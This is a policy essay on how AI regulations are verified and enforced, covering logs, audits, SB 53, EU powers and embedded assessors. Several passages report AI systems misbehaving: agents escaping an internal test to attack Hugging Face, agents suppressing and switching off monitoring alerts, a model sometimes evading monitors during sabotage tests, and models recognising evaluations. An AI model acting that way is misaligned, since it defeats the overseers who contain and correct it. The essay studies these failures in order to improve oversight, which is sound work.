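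A company that sets out to evade detection has more options. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking AI rules into four parts. The checker has to confirm that a company described its declared work accurately, that this work met the rules, that the company's known data centers ran no other large jobs, and that it has no hidden data centers. A company that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. If the first three checks each have a 90% chance of exposing a breach and the fourth has only a 10% chance, the company can use a hidden data center and face a 10% risk of getting caught.

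Improving the log therefore cannot solve the problem of undeclared computing power. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three use hardware: the chip features and network taps described earlier, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner than the hardware checks, but they work less well if only a few loyal employees know about the breach. A domestic regulator can protect a whistleblower more easily than a foreign government can.

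These proposals concern work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A secret operation of that size would have to buy and house its chips, and both leave traces. But running a finished model can take far fewer chips than training it, and Baker and colleagues concede that an advanced model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale. Small amounts of computing, like the old trucks, may fall outside the rule. A lower threshold would cover more of it but would also intrude on many harmless users.

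Work before release is easier to overlook. Anyone can test a public product, but Baker and colleagues note that such tests would not reveal what a company does only in private, including unsafe research. AI systems can cause harm at this stage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If logging began only at release, a lab could do its riskiest work earlier without breaking the rule. The log would have to start during training and cover internal use, so it would contain the lab's most valuable secrets.

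A company could also move the work to a country or state without the rule. Building a data center abroad is slow and expensive, so $k$ is high, but renting computing power in an existing one costs much less. Baker and colleagues therefore want commitments from every country that hosts large amounts of AI computing, and suggest export controls to keep the chips in countries that cooperate. A single regulator may find it simpler to attach the duty to the product, by requiring developers to show records of training and testing before they sell a model. Developers would then need those records wherever they had done the work.

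### Tests passed by a different version

After a model passes its safety tests, the lab may update it, adjust its instructions or remove a filter that slows it down, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone. A commitment to the exact version tested would let an inspector compare it with the version in use and catch a substitution. The comparison also has to include the filters and instructions around the model.

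It wouldn't catch a model that behaves differently because it recognizes a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though less well than people. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize tests and respond differently, but an AI model may learn to do so during training without anyone at the company wanting it to. If so, a larger fine for cheating wouldn't address the problem.

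A regulator might judge an AI service only by its answers instead of relying on internal records. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) studied when such a rule can exclude every provider that breaks it and keep every provider that complies. They proved that this is possible only if any mixture of failing results also fails. Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose, for example, that a school requires each class to average at least 65 in both maths and reading. One class averages 90 in maths and 50 in reading, and another of the same size averages 50 in maths and 90 in reading, so both fail. If the two classes are combined, they average 70 in each subject and pass.

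Checklists are especially vulnerable, because a provider fails if it misses any one item, and a blend of providers with different faults may miss none. The regulator can widen the rule to forbid every such blend, but this also excludes some providers that comply. Rules about a single average avoid the problem. The result assumes that providers calculate their expected profit and that the regulator sees only outputs. A log showing which model answered each request would relax the second assumption, so the theorem partly supports keeping logs as well as testing outputs.

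### Measuring results and varying the checks

The best response to displacement is to measure the harm as well as the recorded steps. The road tests caught Volkswagen because they measured exhaust emissions in normal driving. The chimney monitors in Surat had a similar advantage because they recorded the smoke itself. An AI regulator could buy access to a model under an ordinary customer's name and test whether the promised safeguards work. It could also collect reports of harm from customers and victims, and compare the computing a lab logs with the lab's electricity use and chip purchases.

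Measures of harm have limits too, because catastrophes are so rare that five years without one would be weak evidence that a lab is careful. A regulator therefore has to count smaller failures and near misses, and companies may try to influence which of these count. FMCSA lets trucking companies ask it to disregard crashes they could not have prevented. In data examined by Scott and Balthrop and reported by Lockridge in 2022, companies with one truck disputed 23 of 15,935 crashes (0.1%), while those with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291 (9.2%). Independent drivers have no staff to file the paperwork. This difference made the large companies look 25% safer without making the figures any better at predicting crashes. A large lab could gain a similar advantage over smaller deployers if it could persuade the regulator to exclude incidents from the statistics.

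The regulator should also vary when and what it checks. Under the published one-day-in-six calendar, a factory could pollute on the other five days with no risk of detection by the monitor. If the monitor instead ran unannounced, with a one-in-six chance each day, it would detect pollution on at least one of five dirty days about 60% of the time, with about the same number of readings. An AI regulator might compare logs with electricity bills one month, rerun safety tests the next, and then ask engineers how much time they had for those tests. A lab that didn't know which check was coming would have less reason to move its shortcuts to any particular place.

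Spreading the effort more evenly can be worthwhile even if it lowers the average chance of detection. In the example with three parts at 90% and one at 10%, the average is 70%. If the regulator moved staff until all four were at 50%, the average would fall, but a company looking for the weakest part would face a 50% risk of detection instead of 10%.

Regulators could also find out early whether displacement is happening. FMCSA applied its mandate to nearly every truck at once, so researchers had to compare one-truck businesses with giant fleets. A regulator introducing logs for hospitals or banks that use AI could start with a random half of them, as Gujarat did with its chimney monitors, and count complaints and harmful errors in both halves. If the logged half kept better records but harmed just as many people, the regulator would know to check what the logs left out before extending the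 rule to the rest. There are too few labs for such an experiment, so the regulator would have to rely on the varied checks for them.

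## What AI companies have done after being caught

Outsiders have caught several AI companies breaking a promise or causing harm, and the companies' responses are on record. No law required a verifiable log in any of these cases. The conduct was discovered because a victim noticed it, someone went looking for a missing document, or it had been public all along. The cases are therefore better evidence about what happens after discovery than about how to make discovery more likely.

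### Promises without penalties

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publish reports on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Breaking these promises carried no fine. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on how well they kept them. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

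Wang and colleagues gave points for what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero, the same as a company with no security. OpenAI's high score is equally limited as evidence of safety, because a company can publish a good deal about its models and still lose control of them in a test, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

Sixteen companies made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had published only a draft by the deadline and said the final version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI, pointed out in May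 2025 that xAI had missed its own date, and xAI published the final version in August. Journalists also noticed when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Google published a short report about three weeks later and added detail afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians still accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

Google and xAI both eventually published the documents outsiders had found missing, without facing a fine. Embarrassment may have been enough, which would support the detection-first view. But xAI's framework also came less than three weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and Google had called its March release experimental and might have published a report anyway. Publishing a document is also the easy part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et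 al., 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against standards from other dangerous industries and gave them scores between 8% and 35%.

### The missing risk tiers

SB 53 turned promises of this kind into legal duties in January 2026. About six weeks later, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for severe risks. The framework called for extra safeguards at that level, in case the model deceived people or sabotaged safety research, and the Midas Project saw no sign of those safeguards.

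OpenAI replied that a model needed the safeguards only if it could also work on its own for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In May OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now designates as its safety framework under California law. The framework sets out three tiers of risk for each of three categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For a fourth category, harmful manipulation, it describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory and defines no tiers.

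OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, gave no tier for any of them. OpenAI had instead rated the models under the older Preparedness Framework, and the Midas Project objects that this leaves out loss of control. The Midas Project's September allegation concerns these three releases.

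Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it had promised, and its framework is vaguer than the allegation suggests. OpenAI says in the framework that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers when deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable. It also says it publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model, but it never plainly commits to publishing the tier. OpenAI could argue that it assigned tiers privately. A verifiable log would let an inspector check whether such an assessment existed before the release date, but it couldn't settle what the promise meant.

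The missing tier may matter little for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical", and its description of that level closely resembles the framework's tier 3. Readers can't infer the tier for loss of control in the same way. The card reports that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. The framework puts a model in tier 2 if, among other things, it can "reliably" evade detection. A published tier would have shown whether "sometimes" was judged to amount to "reliably".

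The allegation doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's practice. By the end of September, the Astra card's change log listed a corrected health score and new appendices, but no tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still follows the Preparedness Framework's categories, which suggests that the company has kept to its reading of the law. Neither of the Midas Project's allegations seems to have led to a penalty.

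Anyone who opened the system cards could see that the tiers were missing, so $d$ was already close to one. The consequences-first side can point out that near-certain detection, combined with a small fine that might never be imposed, produced no visible response. But a company that had done nothing wrong would also have had no reason to respond. The case does show a weakness in letting companies write their own rules, because a lab that fears an accusation can promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 lets companies change their safety plans as needed. Nothing indicates that OpenAI worded the May framework loosely because of the February accusation, but a lawyer who had just dealt with one ambiguous promise would have reason to prefer phrases like "where appropriate".

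### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The company had reduced the models' safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and it relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack on Hugging Face that followed, in which hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days. By its own account, OpenAI realized that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before.

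If OpenAI's account is right, deterrence could not have worked in the usual way, because a company can't weigh the risk of exposure for an event it doesn't know about. The prospect of a larger fine might still have led it to build better containment beforehand. Apart from that, the case fits the cooperation-first argument that the company itself should be the first to read the logs.

In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This affects who should write the log, because an agent that can do this might also stop a simple hash-chained log from recording anything. A network tap like Cankaya's would be much harder for an agent to disable because it sits outside the computers the agent can reach.

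OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, although SB 53 apparently didn't require it to. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Goodwill may explain why three labs admitted to serious failures they had no duty to report, but Hugging Face already knew about OpenAI's agents and could have gone public at any time. Once one lab had disclosed a failure, the others had less reason to fear embarrassment from doing the same and more reason to fear being caught staying silent.

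The main events of the following months came close together:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in |
| 4 August | State attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 to models still in training |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with added monitoring |
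| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety documentation during training |
| End of September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to keep everything related to the intrusion. Fifteen states joined the coalition, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a letter makes deletion riskier for the company, but outsiders can't tell whether it complies, whereas commitments handed over in advance would have exposed any deletion.

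### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of Astra, isolated its tests more strictly and monitored every use of the model that involved outside tools. Alerts summon a person who can stop the work. OpenAI also began requiring that, before staff could use a model, it pass alignment tests, which check whether it stays within its instructions. The company paused work that didn't meet these standards until it met them.

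OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Since then, the company has run its most advanced training without live internet access, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. It has also accepted outside assessors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable.

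Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If a week's lead is worth $50 million, as assumed earlier, eleven days of lost training could have cost nearly $80 million. A pause in training may not delay a release by the same amount, so the real figure could be much lower. It would still probably far exceed any fine under SB 53, which is capped at $1 million. The law didn't seem to cover the break-in anyway, so the threat of a fine doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped.

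OpenAI could have had several reasons to add the new controls. Lawsuits and lost customers were obvious risks once the break-in was public. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to contain its agents, because they had broken into its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. In addition, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards at that level even if no agent had ever attacked anyone. The system card attributes some of the new controls to the Hugging Face incident and others to Astra's abilities. Outsiders can't tell how many of the controls OpenAI would have adopted if it hadn't been caught.

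OpenAI's motive for appealing to California is just as unclear. The company had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin notes that OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI may have made the request because it learned from an accident. It may also have already paid for safeguards and want its competitors to pay for them too, a possibility that Fortune raises.

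OpenAI was already obliged to make one change that looked like a response to the scandal over the break-in. On 9 September the nonprofit foundation that controls the company appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, points out that OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorney general of California required it to add a director of this kind by late October. The critics think OpenAI chose the timing for publicity.

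### California's lawsuit

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state brought the complaint under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the caption doesn't mention SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that it couldn't contain its models. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

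The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding evidence. It says the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, hashing the records would not solve the problem, because the regulator would still have to obtain them.

OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. It says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

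California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The complaint names two parts of OpenAI as defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, and reaching $50 million would take 10,000 such violations. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, as California courts have sometimes done in other deception cases.

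Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Taking away profits avoids the problem that a fixed fine can be small compared with the gain, but it deters only if it is nearly certain or comes with a further penalty. If a breach earns $50 million and the company has a 30% chance of having to return it, the company still keeps $35 million on average. An order to change practices could cost OpenAI more than a fine or the surrendered profits, and good logs would help the court check that OpenAI had obeyed.

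The lawsuit can't explain what OpenAI did between July and October unless the company expected it. Its effect on other labs will depend on the outcome and perhaps on what they learn from it. They could conclude that California punishes poor containment, or that a company gets sued if it discloses an incident and admits to 80 others, which might make them less forthcoming. Ziosi and her co-authors write that California still needs to ensure that serious incidents reach the government in enough detail. A stronger reporting duty would make it harder for labs to respond to the lawsuit by disclosing less.

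### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission can fine a developer that ignores a formal request for information or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the AI Act's main duties, so a lab can't save money by refusing to answer in order to hide a breach. The Commission made its first requests for information in August 2026 and later put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

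Asking for information doesn't mean the Commission suspects a breach, and the questions have had little time to change anyone's conduct. But they do raise $d$ without new technology. A lab could still answer falsely, and the Commission would be better able to recognize a lie if it could compare the answer with records the lab had committed to in advance.

### Fines that Clearview AI didn't pay

Older cases are more useful for testing whether large fines work. Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them to identify people. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it nearly €96 million in total for doing so without people's consent or another legal basis. The breach was easy to detect because Clearview advertised its database. The authorities also ordered it to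 stop collecting photographs of their residents or to delete those it had.

Clearview kept collecting photographs after it was caught. It had about three billion in early 2020 and more than thirty billion by September 2024, when the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. France added €5.2 million to its original €20 million fine because Clearview had ignored the French regulator's order. Clearview's chief lawyer called the Dutch decision unenforceable, saying the company had no office or customers in the EU. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb said European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers.

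The basic formula needs one more term to describe this. Write $c$ for the probability that the authority can actually collect a fine it has imposed. The expected penalty is then

$$d \times s \times c \times F.$$

In Clearview's case, $d$ and $s$ were close to one and $F$ was large for a company of its size, but $c$ was close to zero. If Clearview put the chance of ever having to pay at 2%, the expected cost of its €96 million in fines was about €1.9 million. With $c$ that low, a better log or a larger fine would not have changed much.

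Clearview did give way in an American court, where in 2022 it settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union under an Illinois law on biometric data. It agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States. The settlement cost it very little money, but an Illinois judge could enforce it, whereas no European regulator could enforce a fine against the company. The agreement may have changed Clearview's business less than it seems, because the company had already said in 2020 that it was dropping its private customers.

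The large labs are more exposed to European fines than Clearview is, because they have customers and offices in Europe. A small developer that offers its model for download from a country beyond the regulator's reach could be in much the same position as Clearview.

### Grok and the threat of a block

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results in public, so detection required no effort, as with Clearview. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

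The response was much faster this time. On 9 January 2026, X began accepting image requests to Grok on the network only from paying subscribers, though other users could still make such images in Grok's separate app. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. The British regulator Ofcom, which can ask a court to block X in Britain, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. X then said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers, and would block the creation of such images in places where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks, after the company gave them assurances.

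The timing suggests that the threat of losing access to a market can change a company's conduct within days, whereas fines had not changed Clearview's in years. A regulator can order local internet providers to impose a block and doesn't have to collect anything from the company, so $c$ is close to one even for a foreign company. The loss also grows with every day that the company resists.

xAI faced other pressures in the same two weeks, though. American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have hurt xAI far more than losing Indonesia. Newspapers around the world covered the story, and producing sexual images of children is a serious crime in most countries. Any of these pressures could have been enough to make xAI act. xAI also introduced the paywall before the first block, so it had begun reacting to some kind of pressure while the blocks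 were still only a possibility.

The change was also incomplete. Limiting the feature to subscribers looks like displacement, because it moved the conduct to paying users and to an app where the results were less public. After X announced the stricter rules, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and told it that the people shown did not consent. Grok still produced sexualized images in most of their attempts, although its public account on X was posting fewer of them. Regulators who watched only that account would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

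### Reading so few cases

The record includes only companies that were caught, which biases it as evidence about deterrence. Suppose five labs consider skipping a safety assessment, and fear of exposure stops four. Only the fifth makes the news, so the law looks like a failure even though it deterred 80% of the breaches. The law can also look more effective than it is. If four labs skip the assessment unnoticed and the fifth is caught and reforms, the law looks like a success.

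A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Clearview shows that near-certain detection and large fines don't always stop a company, and OpenAI's pauses show that a lab may face serious consequences even when the statutory fine is trivial or doesn't apply. But we can't use these cases to estimate a probability or the size of an effect. They also can't show how much a verifiable log would have added, since none of these companies had to keep one.

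Anthropic and Meta may become a rough comparison group for OpenAI, because they disclosed breakouts of their own in July but California's lawsuit names only OpenAI. If OpenAI improves its containment much more than they do over the next year, the lawsuit would be a plausible reason. Another would be that OpenAI's incident was apparently the most serious and gave its engineers the most to fix.

That improvement would be hard to measure. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control means little without the number of tests, and it may rise as monitoring improves, just as Danish air traffic controllers reported many more incidents once it was safe to do so. If a lab reported 200 next year, it might have become more careless or it might be noticing incidents it used to miss. A regulator could not tell which without knowing how many tests the lab ran and how closely it monitored them.

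## Who records, who reads and who can act under present AI rules

SB 53 mostly requires summaries from AI labs, along with short reports when something serious goes wrong. A lab does not have to tell California how many safety tests it ran, or how often a model escaped its controls during them. Even a complete log would deter labs only if someone had the right to read it, the skill to understand it and the power to act on it, and present rules rarely give all three to the same body.

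### What labs must write down

According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard for what labs disclose, but they must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If it redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full text for five years, but this duty doesn't cover the test results and system logs behind the document.

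The incident reports that California requires are also short. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists what they must contain: the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state learns from a report that something happened, but it can't check the lab's account without records that the lab doesn't have to attach.

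The EU asks for more. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Those with the most capable models must also track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, turns that phrase into deadlines:

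| Rule | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

### Who reads the reports, and who can act

California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, receives the incident reports but can't fine anyone. If it suspects that a report is false, it has to persuade the attorney general to take up the case. Ziosi and her co-authors at Carnegie list several choices California still has to make, including how to sort incoming reports by urgency and how detailed the safety frameworks should be. They also want the state to strengthen the supply of people and organizations able to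 evaluate models. The later jobs of people who worked on the Carnegie report show how small that supply is: one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 also does not let the state intervene quickly. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no emergency response if officials learn that a catastrophe is about to happen. The attorney general can still ask a court for an order under other laws, as he did against OpenAI, but he filed that case almost four months after the company disclosed the break-in. New York's law creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and so may be quicker to recognize an evasive answer.

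The European AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct a problem or withdraw the model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, each assigned six people to a single lab in autumn 2026. At that rate the unit could staff six teams, with nobody left for other companies. It could hire outside experts, and it has only a few labs to watch closely, so 36 people may be enough to follow up serious suspicions, but they are too few to read logs routinely by hand.

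The AI Office also has to know when to ask. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from an OpenAI blog post. The post was published twelve days before the office's enforcement powers began.

### Employees who already know

A regulator with too few people to read the records can rely on people who see them in their jobs. The AI Office has reportedly opened three channels: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential one for people who work with AI developers.

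California's channel is narrower. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) describes whistleblower protections as "key instruments" of transparency. But late amendments limited who qualifies and weakened the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the public, even if the lab has broken no rule. An engineer on a product team who notices that a monitor has been off for a week doesn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the lab was breaking the law, but a lab can do many dangerous things legally.

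Whistleblowers and verifiable logs would work well together. A random sample will probably miss a rare breach, but an employee can tell the regulator which day to look at. If the lab has already given the regulator a commitment to that day's log, it can't rewrite the entries undetected after hearing of the complaint. The regulator may be able to prove the breach from the log without asking the employee to testify against her employer.

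### Assessors inside the labs

In autumn 2026, two labs let outsiders read some of their internal records voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit. METR's six staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators place in the largest banks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms vary a good deal:

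| Assessor and lab | Size or length | What the lab can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people | customer data, privileged legal advice, details of model design and similar categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people, four months | confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
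| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks | non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). These terms are better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that allowed Anthropic to block publication or redact any part, though Anthropic did neither.

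OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, but the company's arrangement is more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

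The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. Transluce will examine at least one internal model, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public won't see the findings about internal models.

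A verifiable log would help with Apollo's restriction on staff remarks. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but it can publish the engineer's claim only if it finds independent proof, such as an authentic record of the monitor's status.

### Who chooses the assessors, and who pays them

Each lab chose its own assessors. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and office space, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). It has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could withstand losing a lab's goodwill. These unpaid arrangements avoid half of the problem in Gujarat, where factories both chose and paid their auditors.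 But a lab can decline to renew an arrangement that embarrassed it, and an assessor that needs access for its research has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the least independent of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work isn't an outside check, though it may well make models safer, as the cooperation-first view would predict.

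Labs have good reason to limit assessors' access, because each additional assessor is another way for secrets to leak. The assessor METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What the assessors have found

METR's reviews show how much a skilled reader can add. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, but found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey. A hash would not have exposed that mistake, because the survey data could have been authentic.

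In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For October, METR separately estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). This estimate doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because it measures something slightly different at a later date.

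Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to state its conclusions and to list the important evidence it had to leave out. If Anthropic had also published a hash of the redacted material, a regulator who later obtained the material could at least confirm that it was what METR had seen.

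Assessors have also tested companies' monitoring systems. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found some.

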